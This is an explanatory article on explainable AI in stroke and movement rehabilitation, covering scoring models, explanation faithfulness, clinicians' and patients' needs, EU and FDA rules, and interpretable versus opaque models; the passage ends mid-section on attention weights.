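# Explainable AI in clinical rehabilitation: what it offers clinicians and where it falls short

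## What rehabilitation models predict and what an explanation is

Rehabilitation helps people regain or keep everyday function after a stroke, an injury or a long illness. Much of the work is judging movement, such as how far a patient can reach, how steadily she walks, and whether a month of exercises made a difference. Therapists do this by eye, with a stopwatch and with rating scales. Engineers now build machine-learning models, which are programs that derive a rule from recorded examples, to do parts of the same job. Many of these models give an answer without a readable reason. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) refers to methods meant to supply that reason.

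There is still little research on explainable AI in rehabilitation. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work published between 2020 and 2025 and included ten rehabilitation studies that used an explanation method. Stroke was the most common condition in these studies.

### Three kinds of output

A model that scores movement assigns a label or number to how well a patient performed an exercise. This is harder than the activity recognition in a fitness watch, which only has to separate walking from running. Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2025), in *A Standardized Benchmark for Skeleton-Based Rehabilitation Assessment Using Deep Learning*, give the example of a squat, where the model must determine whether the patient did it correctly and how far it strayed from the ideal. Their archive gathers 60 public datasets, 39 with categories such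 as correct and incorrect, and 21 with a continuous score. The scores measure different things. In one repository, an expert rated each exercise from 0 to 100, and the archive's yes-or-no version counts everything up to 50 as incorrect. In another, the score for nursing-home residents' daily exercises is the severity of their Alzheimer's disease.

In *An Intelligible AI-Driven Decision Support System for Poststroke Mobility Assessment*, Liaw, Raab and colleagues (2025) recorded 100 patients with one-sided weakness after a stroke as they walked along a ten-metre walkway. A board of five experts watched the videos and gave each patient a Stroke Mobility Score, the sum of six subscores from 0 (no findings) to 3 for trunk posture, leg movement, arm movement, speed, fluency and stability. The researchers then trained two models to reproduce the board's scores from the motion data and a note of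 any walking aid. On 35 patients held back for testing, a small decision tree accounted for 82% of the variance in the board's total scores and a neural network for 87%.

Gesture recognition estimates which movement a patient is attempting. A powered hand brace needs this estimate to assist the movement. *Sensor-Based Hand and Upper-Limb Movement Intention Recognition in Post-Stroke Rehabilitation* (Shin, Oh and Cha, 2026) found only 17 eligible studies of such sensing after stroke, with uses that included robots, braces, electrical stimulation of muscles and feedback during training. *A Novel Bilateral Data Fusion Approach for EMG-Driven Deep Learning* (Anastasiev, Kadone and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical classification task. Electrodes were placed on the forearm and the base of the thumb of 25 patients who had had a stroke within the previous eight weeks. A network classified the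 signals as rest, a fist, wrist flexion, wrist extension, an open hand, an index pinch or a raised thumb, and was right about 82% of the time. In a brace, an error could open a patient's hand while they are trying to grip.

The third output is a forecast, which nobody can check on the day the model produces it. The review *Advancements in markerless motion capture systems for upper limb functional assessment* describes a study that forecast arm recovery for patients in the subacute phase, the first weeks and months after a stroke. The study's random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, outperformed traditional statistical methods. Aravindkumar and colleagues describe a similar forecast of whether patients would regain safe balance. It depended mainly on a clinical motor score and the condition of the corticospinal tract, the main nerve pathway from the brain's movement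 areas to the spinal cord.

### From a recording to numbers

Marker-based motion capture gives the most exact movement data. Several cameras track reflective balls taped to the body, and software reconstructs their positions in three dimensions. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* points out that the equipment is too expensive and takes too long to set up for routine care. Researchers therefore increasingly use ordinary or depth-camera video to estimate a skeleton, which is a list of joint positions for every frame. Wearable motion sensors, often inside a smartwatch, record acceleration and rotation. Force plates in the floor measure how hard and in which direction the foot pushes.

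Electromyography (EMG) measures the electrical activity of muscles through the skin. It can register effort that produces little visible movement, which makes it attractive after a stroke. But the signal is inconsistent, and *Recent Advances in Sensor-Based Upper-Limb and Hand Exoskeletons for Post-Stroke Rehabilitation* lists spasticity, fatigue, opposing muscles that contract together, small shifts of the electrodes and day-to-day variation among the reasons.

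Clinical scores can also serve as a model's input or as the target it predicts. The best known for the arm is the Fugl-Meyer Assessment of the upper extremity, in which a therapist rates a series of movements on a three-point scale, up to a total of 66 for full function. *Evaluating Stroke-Related Motor Impairment and Recovery Using Macroscopic and Microscopic Features* used muscle signals from a pinch grip to predict Fugl-Meyer scores with a typical error of about three points, though it included only 11 patients.

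Researchers must choose what form of the recording to give the model, and that choice shapes every later explanation. One option is to reduce the recording to a table of named, defined features. Jose, Munoz-Novoa and Alt Murphy (2024), in *A Reliable and Valid Assessment of Upper Limb Movement Quality After Stroke*, did this for drinking from a glass. Trunk displacement is the furthest distance the breastbone marker travels forward. Smoothness is the number of times the hand speeds up and slows down. A perfectly smooth performance has four, one for each phase except the sip, and the study's patients averaged 20. Liaw and colleagues computed 680 features for every pair of strides.

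The other option is to give the model the signal itself, after some filtering. In the work of Anastasiev and colleagues, one gesture attempt is 750 samples on each of four channels, or 3,000 numbers. One squat recording in the archive of Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues has 557 frames, 18 joints and three coordinates per joint, or 30,078 numbers. None of these numbers has a clinical name. Gait laboratories still rarely use this option. In *Scoping Review of Machine Learning Techniques in Marker-Based Clinical Gait Analysis*, Dibbern, Krzak and colleagues (2025) counted only six of 105 studies whose best method was a long short-term memory network, which reads the whole time series in order.

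### How a neural network classifies

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In the gesture network of Anastasiev and colleagues, the first layer has 24 small filters. Each filter slides along the recording and covers six consecutive samples (six milliseconds of muscle activity) on all four channels at a time. Its output is high where the signal resembles the pattern of its weights. A second layer of 48 filters combines these outputs, two further layers process the result as a sequence, and the last layer produces one raw score per gesture. The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With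 raw scores of 2 for a fist, 1 for a pinch and 0 for rest, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network predicts a fist.

Training sets the weights without a person choosing them. It starts from random values, compares the output with the gesture the patient was attempting, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Anastasiev and colleagues allowed up to 300 passes through their data.

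The reported layer sizes imply about 49,000 weights and constants. Anyone with the file can print them all, but reading them would not help a therapist understand the model. A weight in the first layer multiplies a voltage from one electrode at one instant, and whether that pushes the answer towards "fist" or "pinch" depends on thousands of other weights in later layers. No weight corresponds to finger strength or spasticity. Retraining the model from different random values would typically produce different weights and much the same accuracy.

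### What counts as an explanation

An interpretable model is one whose working a person can read and follow. The decision trees of Liaw and colleagues are interpretable because none has more than five levels of questions, so a therapist can trace a patient's score from the first question to the last. People cannot read their neural network directly, so it needed a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training. They shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much the predictions got worse. Other post-hoc methods include SHAP and LIME, which credit each feature with part of a single prediction, and saliency maps, which colour the stretches of a recording that influenced the output. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) concede in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that how simple a model must be to count as readable is partly a matter of taste.

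Explanations also differ in scope. The shuffling test describes how the model behaves on average across many patients. A therapist treating one patient usually wants to know what influenced that patient's score, and a feature that ranks high overall may not have affected it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, gave the distinction its usual form and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where faithfulness has legal consequences. Clinicians can easily say whether an explanation is plausible, but checking its faithfulness requires a test against the model. How best to run such a test remains an open problem, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models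 with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define reliance as how far the model's output changes a person's own estimate. A physiotherapist can report on a questionnaire that she trusts a system and then ignore it, or distrust it and follow it because the clinic is busy. They call reliance appropriate when the clinician follows the model where it does better than she would alone and disregards it where it does worse. Over-reliance is following it where it does worse.

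### A patient lifts a cup

An invented patient, whose values are close to the averages that Jose and colleagues measured, reaches for a cup of water 30 centimetres from the edge of the table. A person with a healthy arm can reach it without leaning, which *Reliability of Upper Limb Kinematic Variables* gives as the reason for the distance. The patient leans 12 centimetres forward, lifts his shoulder and needs 12 seconds for the whole task. Leaning and lifting the shoulder are forms of compensation, which make up for the elbow extension and shoulder control that his arm has lost. A model scores his movement 1 out of 3.

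Suppose the manufacturer has added a text generator trained on therapists' written comments, and it prints "Low score because of forward trunk lean." The therapist saw the lean, so she agrees. But in the training data the patients who leaned were nearly always slow as well, and the model's score depends on time alone. An engineer can show this by editing the recording. Removing the lean without changing the timing leaves the score at 1, while speeding up the movement without removing the lean raises it to 3. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful to the model, and it can misdirect treatment. If the patient spends a month learning to reach upright at the same slow pace, his score will not change, though it would improve if he learned to move faster while still leaning.

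Now replace the generator with a method that reports the truth: the score is low because the task took 12 seconds. This is faithful, and for planning treatment it is useless. The therapist had a stopwatch. She still has no idea whether the patient is slow because his elbow will not straighten, because his grip is unsure or because he is afraid of spilling. (To a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, the same sentence would be very useful, since it reveals an expensive stopwatch.)

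### Why this score, and why this movement

The therapist's frustration comes from confusing why the model gave a score with why the patient moves a certain way. An engineer can answer the first question by changing the model's inputs, but the second is about the patient's nerves, muscles, habits and fears. An explanation method addresses only the model's computation, even when it uses medical terms.

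Carriero and colleagues show how much an explanation of a model's predictions can differ from the causes of a disease. They simulated patients with suspected kidney disease, so that they knew every cause in advance, and trained a model on 20,000 of them. The model predicted well, ranking a patient with the disease above one without it 80% of the time. According to SHAP, the most influential feature was an insulin prescription, which had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. It stood in for diabetes, a real cause that the model had no data on. Smoking did cause disease by raising blood pressure, but it came last because blood pressure already carried the same information. Higher age appeared to lower the risk, although in the simulation it increased the risk. This happened because the data included only people in hospital, and the younger ones were more often there because of their kidneys.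 All three findings described the data correctly, but treating the first as medical advice and stopping insulin could do serious harm. A readable model would not have helped, since its rules would have shown the same correlations.

The gait study by Liaw and colleagues contains a real example of this. Both its decision tree and its neural network relied most on whether the patient used a walking cane to predict the stability subscore. This makes sense as an account of the score, because unsteady people carry canes and the experts could see them on the video, but it doesn't mean that taking the cane away would make a patient steadier. The models also disagree about other features. The tree's second most important feature, how long the other foot stays on the ground, ranks 221st for the network, although the two predict the subscore about equally well. Part of the gap may arise because the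 researchers ranked the features differently for each model, and because many gait features overlap and can replace one another. Even so, the disagreement weakens the researchers' suggestion that key features may help to identify targets for therapy, since two good models of the same gait produce different lists.

A better score can mislead in the same way. *Using MediaPipe to track upper-limb reaching movements after stroke* followed people practising a reaching task and found signs that larger shoulder movements accounted for part of the improvement at the hand. A model that scored only the hand would show improvement, and a faithful explanation would correctly attribute the score to the hand's movement. Neither would show whether the arm had recovered or the patient had become better at compensating.

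To find out, clinicians need evidence from outside the model. Dibbern and colleagues note that even a full laboratory gait recording needs to be accompanied by a physical examination of things such as strength, joint range and muscle shortening. For the man with the cup, the therapist can hold his trunk against the back of the chair and ask him to reach again. If his elbow now straightens, he was already able to straighten it but wasn't doing so. If his hand stops short of the cup, he was leaning to make up for his arm's limited reach.

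## Deciding what has to be explained, and to whom

The therapist who holds the man's trunk against his chair must decide whether the exercises should break a habit of leaning or extend the reach of his arm. An explanation is useful if it helps with decisions like this one, and different decisions need different explanations. A team that builds or buys a scoring system should therefore decide what needs explaining before choosing a method. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work by software engineers as four questions: who receives the explanation, what it covers, in what situation they need it, and who or what gives it.

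### The decisions and the questions they raise

Before the clinic uses the system, whoever decides whether to adopt it must ask whether the model works on patients like the clinic's. Once the system prints a score of 1 out of 3, the therapist must accept or reject that score. She needs to know whether it is based on the man's movement or on something irrelevant, such as the cup blocking the camera's view of his elbow.

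Choosing the next exercise raises the harder question of what the patient would have to do differently. The model can be used to work out only what would change its own score. Setting a goal for the coming month involves a forecast, so the team will ask how far similar patients usually get and how uncertain the forecast is. If his score was 2 last month, they also need to know whether he has got worse or somebody placed the sensors differently.

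Someone then has to explain the result to the patient, who will probably want to know what to do on his next attempt. A ranked list of joint angles won't help him with that.

### What clinicians ask for

Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about how to introduce an AI system that assesses stroke survivors' exercises. Ten of the professionals were physiotherapists or occupational therapists with experience of stroke. The researchers presented a neural network trained on 300 exercise recordings of 15 stroke survivors. It judged whether a patient reached the full range of motion, moved smoothly and avoided compensatory movements. Its F1-scores, which combine false alarms and missed errors, were 82%, 79% and 77% respectively.

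Most participants could not say whether such numbers were good enough. When the researchers asked for a minimum, they named figures from 80% to 90%, though one did not know whether that was possible. Another said 70 to 80% might be enough when a therapist makes the final assessment, but a system working alone would need at least 95%. Participants found it more helpful to hear how closely the model matched the level of agreement between two therapists. They also wanted evidence of a practical benefit, such as time saved, and a trial period to get to know the system as they would a new colleague.

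The tutorial explained the model's inputs and outputs, but understanding varied widely. When participants guessed the model's three outputs from a new patient's measurements, three of the 16 got all of them right. Two got none, including an occupational therapist with the highest self-rated experience with technology in the group, so such ratings seem a poor guide to who needs training.

Lee and colleagues also asked participants to rank three types of explanation: feature importance from SHAP, a counterfactual, and examples of similar recordings. Participants ranked examples first for getting to know the system. For judging an individual score, examples and feature importance each received 33.9% in the therapists' rankings and counterfactuals received 32.2%, which amounts to no preference among ten people. Their reasons are more useful than the rankings. Some found examples the easiest to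 check, while others objected that stroke survivors differ too much for a similar case to help. Several had to ask how to read the SHAP chart. One therapist liked counterfactuals because they show what therapists want to achieve, such as a movement without compensation. Reading counterfactuals as goals is risky, because a counterfactual only describes a change that would flip the model's output, and the patient may be unable to make that change.

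A larger comparison, though from hospital wards, favoured feature attribution. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. Participants reported greater trust and understanding with feature attributions than with counterfactuals or if-then rules, and nearly half wanted several types together. The researchers did not test explanations that show similar cases, so the result does not contradict the ranking by Lee and colleagues. The study also gives little evidence about whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, because a clinician had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk and participants therefore saw no predictions they should have rejected.

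For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the model was trained on, so they could tell whether their own patient belonged to that population. They also asked for clinically meaningful performance figures, specific warnings against misuse, and a short summary with optional detail.

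In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, the group's second analysis of the same interviews, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (November 2026) report that clinicians cared more about what to do with an output than about how the model had produced it. Clinicians wanted to know the model's limits and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical settings and performance metrics. One expert doubted that doctors fully understand such metrics. Doctors know that a higher AUC (how often a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it) is better, but this expert thought most of them assume that it holds equally for every patient.

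Some clinicians experimented with a model to learn how it behaved. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually vigorous 80-year-old to see how the prediction changed. This is a sensible way to explore a model, but basing treatment on the result is dangerous because the prediction reflects data from 70-year-olds, who may differ from fit 80-year-olds in ways that matter for the outcome. A developer who sees users doing this can infer that the model lacks a measure of fitness, or at least that the screen needs a warning.

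None of these eight clinicians worked in rehabilitation. They were the only volunteers among the 26 invited, and Mingels and colleagues suspect that enthusiasts are over-represented. Still, their priorities are similar enough to those of the stroke therapists in Singapore to guide a first list of requirements.

Sporsem and colleagues went beyond asking clinicians what they wanted and observed them using a system over 18 months at a Norwegian hospital. Its model uses a three-minute video to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain damage. The developers first tried standard explanation methods, which did not satisfy the clinicians. They then built a working application and tested it on nine infants. For each infant, the clinicians decided on treatment before seeing the prediction, then gave the team feedback. They came to trust the predictions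 once they could examine them in detail against their own assessments, and a simple graph of the prediction was enough for this. Because only three clinicians took part and they had already decided on treatment when they saw the predictions, the study shows how trust developed but cannot show whether the system improved care.

Clinicians who read an explanation only when they disagree with the model save time, but they can miss mistakes that they and the model both make. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, an HIV clinician said that they would open an explanation if the model's risk estimate differed from their own, but probably not if the two matched. Shared mistakes may be common in rehabilitation, because many scoring models learn from therapists' ratings and can pick up the therapists' habitual errors along with their skill. A clinic could guard against this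 by reviewing, each month, a few scores on which therapist and model agreed.

Demand for explanations may also fade. Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that explanations matter most for establishing initial trust and become less important as users grow familiar with a tool. However, trust based on familiarity may no longer be justified when a manufacturer updates the model or the clinic starts treating a different group of patients.

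### What patients and caregivers ask for

The clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) worried about how AI tools would affect their relationships with patients. In *From Dyad to Triad*, Rajpura and Meena (2026) asked patients themselves about explanations. They worked with three stroke survivors and three family caregivers at a rehabilitation centre in central India. Two of the survivors had moderate to severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage that makes an ordinary interview difficult.

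The participants first tried a brain-computer interface. It uses electrical activity at the scalp to detect whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand, then moves the arm with a powered frame. They then watched seven two-minute films about a patient called Sunita. In one, the system reports a weak signal and tells her to focus more, without explaining how. In another, her doctor praises her progress while the screen shows 58 out of 100. After each film, a facilitator asked what information would help Sunita.

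The three survivors disagreed on nearly everything that a designer would want to know:

- One woman wanted a short report, while a man with aphasia wanted a separate score for every task.
- When doctor and machine disagreed, two survivors sided with the doctor. The third trusted the machine because he considered numbers more objective.
- Two wanted the machine itself to tell them what had gone wrong. The other, who was anxious about technology, preferred to hear it from his family.

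All participants said they would work harder whichever assessment they believed. That is encouraging, but patients might be expected to say this in front of a doctor, and the facilitators were a rehabilitation physician and a neurologist who had treated the participants for between six months and two years. One of them saw the problem during the discussion of trust and remarked, "If I wasn't here, you'd say machine."

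The facilitators influenced the results in other ways too. The woman asked twice for a small report, but a facilitator then summed up with "they want full report". When the man with aphasia said it would be good for the machine to know his other thoughts, the facilitator did not ask him why. The conversation moved to another participant, and the facilitator tried to get that person to express the expected worry about privacy. Rajpura and Meena disclose these episodes and recommend that facilitators record and explore minority views before summarising, and follow up on answers that surprise them.

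Some of their techniques worked well. The man with aphasia did not respond to technical questions about signal quality, but when a facilitator compared the problem to poor mobile phone reception, he asked the system to tell him what mistake he was making. Either-or questions also drew clear answers, although a forced choice can make a weak preference look firm. Rajpura and Meena do not generalise about what stroke survivors want, but three people are enough to show that one fixed report will not suit everybody and that a therapist's guess is a poor substitute for asking the patient.

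Patients may also react to the mere mention of AI. In the survey *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, participants read hypothetical scenarios and trusted a doctor working alone the most and a doctor with AI support the least. Yet they preferred decisions that the doctor had made with a rule-based risk tool, so they did not object to calculation itself. A therapist who presents a score may do well to say what the system measured and that she made the decision herself.

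### Explanations for a course of treatment

Explanations in radiology usually concern a single image, but a rehabilitation model may score the same patient every week for months, while the patient learns, tires and recovers. Aravindkumar and colleagues argue that explanations in rehabilitation should therefore guide the clinician's next step and stay similar from session to session unless something meaningful has changed. They should also remain reliable when the patient is tired or the sensors are placed slightly differently.

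Suppose in the first week the system attributes most of the man's low score to his trunk lean and a little to his slowness. A week later the score is the same, but the system attributes most of it to his slowness and a little to his trunk lean. The therapist might now stop working on his posture and start training speed. If he moves exactly as before and only the camera has shifted, she has changed his treatment for no reason.

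A buyer can ask the manufacturer to test whether the system's explanations are consistent. The tester records a patient twice on the same day, repositions the sensors in between, and compares the two explanations. Large differences would be a warning. However, consistency alone is not enough, because a system that gave trunk lean as the explanation for every patient, every week, would be consistent but useless.

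The demand for guidance is harder to meet, but an explanation can at least refer to things a therapist can train. A therapist can respond to "insufficient elbow extension" with an examination and perhaps an exercise, but can't do either with "high value in frame 212". Developers therefore need to consider the therapist when they choose the model's inputs.

Aravindkumar and colleagues base their case more on the nature of the work than on experiments. They found that few rehabilitation studies had rigorously evaluated explanations with clinicians or patients, and that there was little evidence on how stable explanations are over time. No one has yet shown that more consistent explanations lead to better therapy.

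### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover each system's accuracy, limits and intended purpose. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance and disregard their output. Neither article prescribes SHAP, saliency maps or any other explanation method.

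These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The later date covers AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Under the current device rules, most software that informs treatment decisions needs this approval. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly, so a hospital that wants explanations should write them into its contract.

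The earlier date applies to a list of sensitive uses, including deciding on behalf of a public authority who is eligible for healthcare services. A recovery forecast that helps determine who gets a publicly funded rehabilitation place could be one of these uses. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by such a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives no such right to a patient whose therapist only consults an exercise score.

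European data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about credit scoring, that handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement. The rule generally does not apply when a therapist genuinely weighs the computer's score and makes the decision herself.

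US law deals with explanation in its definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Under the statute that the guidance interprets, such software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from the body, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of its recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. For this last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the intended patients, the required inputs, the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation, very little of which a SHAP chart alone would supply.

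The first condition rules out the exemption for much rehabilitation software. A gesture classifier that uses muscle signals remains a device however good its explanations are, because it analyses signals from the body. A model that scores movement from video is likely to remain a device too. A forecast that uses only age and clinical scores could qualify for the exemption if a clinician can review its basis. An app that advises patients directly does not meet the condition about health professionals.

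### Matching the explanation to the question

The table pairs each question with a type of explanation worth testing first with the people who will use the system. The pairings are based on what each type of explanation can express and on what clinicians and patients want.

| Question | Who asks it | Type of explanation to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model work on patients like ours? | Buyer, or therapist new to the system | Description of the training patients, comparison with agreement between therapists, similar past cases, local trial |
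| Should I accept this score? | Therapist | Feature attribution or saliency map, next to the recording |
| What would change the score? | Therapist choosing an exercise | Counterfactual, followed by a physical examination |
| Why has the score changed since last time? | Therapist and patient | Feature attributions for both sessions, side by side |
| How far is recovery likely to go? | Team and patient setting a goal | Forecast with its uncertainty, feature attribution, outcomes of similar patients |
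| What should I do on the next attempt? | Patient or caregiver | One plain instruction, with more detail on request |
| What part did the system play in refusing me a place? | Patient | Written account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

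## Choosing an interpretable model or explaining an opaque one

Most of these explanations require a trained model. Before training or buying one, a team can choose between a model that therapists can understand directly and an opaque model with explanations added afterwards. Some researchers reject opaque models for serious decisions, even with good explanations. Others think explanations matter less than proof that the system works.

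### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for interpretable models. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. By that definition, a simple points formula in a commercial product is also a black box if the vendor keeps it secret, but a hospital could change that by insisting on seeing the formula.

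Her central premise is that an explanation of a model too complicated to read must differ from that model somewhere. Suppose an engineer trains a simpler model to imitate the opaque one and offers it as the explanation. If the imitation gave the same answer in every case, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, and the therapist doesn't know which one.

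Even an imitation that gives the same answers may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, American software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of relying on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in those data, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race. The same problem arises with the man with the cup, because patients who lean are usually also slow.

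She also objects that many explanations leave out too much. From a saliency map that highlights the trunk, a therapist can't tell whether the lean lowered the score or an upright posture raised it. Black boxes are also hard to combine with outside knowledge. If the man hurt his shoulder last week, the therapist may want to adjust his score, but she can't tell how much the score already reflects the injury. Long input lists also lead to clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if staff mistype 1% of them, over half the forms will contain a mistake.

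The choice also depends on how accurate interpretable models are. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least where the data consist of meaningful, named features. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions considerably. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and says she has yet to find such a decision that needed a black box.

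The first premise applies most strongly to imitation models. Other explanations report an experiment on the model itself, such as "the score fell by 0.2 when the software blanked out the trunk". Such a statement can be exactly true but may still give too little information to be useful. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, adds that an explanation can be simplified and still be good. The ideal gas law, for example, helps people understand gases even though it is false of every real gas.

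A more practical reply is that some problems are too complex for interpretable models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes this point and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin concedes that interpretability is harder to define for images, though she thinks designers can make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. So the disagreement matters most for video, muscle signals and other raw recordings of movement.

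### What readable models cost in accuracy

In Liaw and colleagues' study of walking after stroke, the decision trees performed almost as well as the neural networks on the total score, but the gap was often much larger on the subscores, which a therapist would need to decide what to work on.

| Score | Variance explained by decision tree | Variance explained by neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk posture | 37% | 58% |
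| Leg movement | 51% | 59% |
| Arm movement | 40% | 61% |
| Gait speed | 77% | 77% |
| Gait fluency | 54% | 76% |
| Stability | 86% | 85% |
| Total | 82% | 87% |

The trees did well where a few named features contain most of the information, as walking speed does for the speed subscore. Fluency depends more on how a movement changes over time. Features that describe the shape of the joint-angle curves made up 73% of the networks' top features, compared with 20% of the trees'. The totals look similar because errors in the subscores partly cancelled out.

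This looks like a substantial price for readability, but it may only be the price of these particular trees. Liaw and colleagues used a method from 1984 called CART, which picks one question at a time and never goes back to revise an earlier choice. Rudin warns specifically against judging interpretable models by CART. Newer methods search for the whole tree that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of endpoints

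where λ sets the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, the tree gains another endpoint only if that removes at least one percentage point of error. For a continuous score, a squared error would replace the first term. Nobody has reported such a tree for these patients, so the gap could be smaller than the table suggests.

A readable model can also work on whole movement curves. Yoon, Jeon and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable classification for multivariate gait analysis of cerebral palsy*, analysed 833 people, of whom 333 had cerebral palsy. They used the bending angles of the hip, knee and ankle over one full step cycle. Their method, sparse discriminant analysis, learns a weight for each joint at each moment, multiplies the angles by these weights and adds everything up:

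score = ∫ w_hip(t) · hip(t) dt + ∫ w_knee(t) · knee(t) dt + ∫ w_ankle(t) · ankle(t) dt

During training, one penalty pushes the weights to exactly zero for phases of the step that add little, and another keeps the remaining weights smooth. A clinician can then plot the weights to see which phases matter. For the knee, much of the signal was near the end of the swing, when the leg should straighten before the foot lands.

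The model separated people with cerebral palsy from those without it 92% of the time. It was much worse at grading severity on the Gross Motor Function Classification System, where level 1 is the mildest. It told level 1 from level 2 in 67% of cases, while always answering "level 2" would have been right in 54%. It told level 2 from level 3 in 86% of cases, while always answering "level 2" would have been right in 78%, and it graded half of the level 3 patients as level 2. A more complex model might do better, but Yoon and colleagues did not test one. It might also fail, since experts disagree about neighbouring levels.

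The best evidence that raw signals favour opaque models comes from outside rehabilitation. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, compared three approaches on data from wrist or ankle sensors:

| Approach | Lying or stepping | Epileptic seizure or not |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on named components | 81.1% | 63.6% |
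| Neural network on summary features, explained with SHAP | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| Neural network on the raw signal | 99.0% | 87.8% |

Besides having to be readable, the linear model had less information to work with. It received only the average of each component, while the feature-based network also received minimums, maximums and measures of spread. A small decision tree with those richer features would have been a fairer comparison. On the lying-or-stepping task, which had only 14 participants, the researchers also used the evaluation recordings to decide when to stop training the raw-signal networks and kept the best of five versions, which tends to inflate the result. Still, a gap of 24 points in detecting seizures is too large to ignore, and missing a seizure can be dangerous.

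### Opaque models with readable outputs

The "inherently interpretable components" in the title of Kuschel and colleagues' paper are parts of the signal, and the model that processes the signal is still opaque, as they acknowledge when comparing the three approaches. Their software splits a recording into parts that a clinician can name, such as the average heart rate and its variation from moment to moment. These parts add up to the original recording. The software then reduces as many of them as it can while keeping the network's output almost unchanged, and the parts it cannot reduce are the explanation. The network loses no accuracy because it still receives the raw signal.

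*PhaseAware* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to rehabilitation exercises. The system scores squats and is meant to sort recordings for a therapist, who would review the borderline cases. It divides each recording into descent, bottom and ascent, and the body into trunk, arms and legs. After scoring the squat, the software blanks out one phase or body part at a time and measures how much the score changes. It then shows the therapist which parts had the largest effect, as places to look.

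Zheng and colleagues call PhaseAware interpretable, but its score comes from a neural network with 170,721 trained weights and constants. Its typical error on one public dataset was 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.033 for the next best network. On a second dataset its error was 0.097, almost the same as a plain neural network's 0.099. They compared PhaseAware only with other neural networks, so the results cannot show how much less accurate a readable model would have been.

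The review cues have two weaknesses that a buyer should know about. They record only the size of a change in the score, so "trunk, ascent" could mean that the trunk movement raised or lowered it. The three phases are equal thirds of the recording, so part of a slow descent will be labelled "bottom".

For low-scoring squats, the cues shifted from the legs towards the trunk and arms. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to recognise compensation. They may be right, but they had also trained it on artificial recordings with added trunk compensation and reduced scores, so the shift may simply reflect those recordings. They have not yet tested with therapists whether the cues save time or improve decisions, and they warn against treating the cues as causes.

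### Attention weights

Some networks contain numbers that look like a built-in explanation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses a step called attention to combine information from different moments of a recording. It gives each moment a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes a weighted average:

result = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

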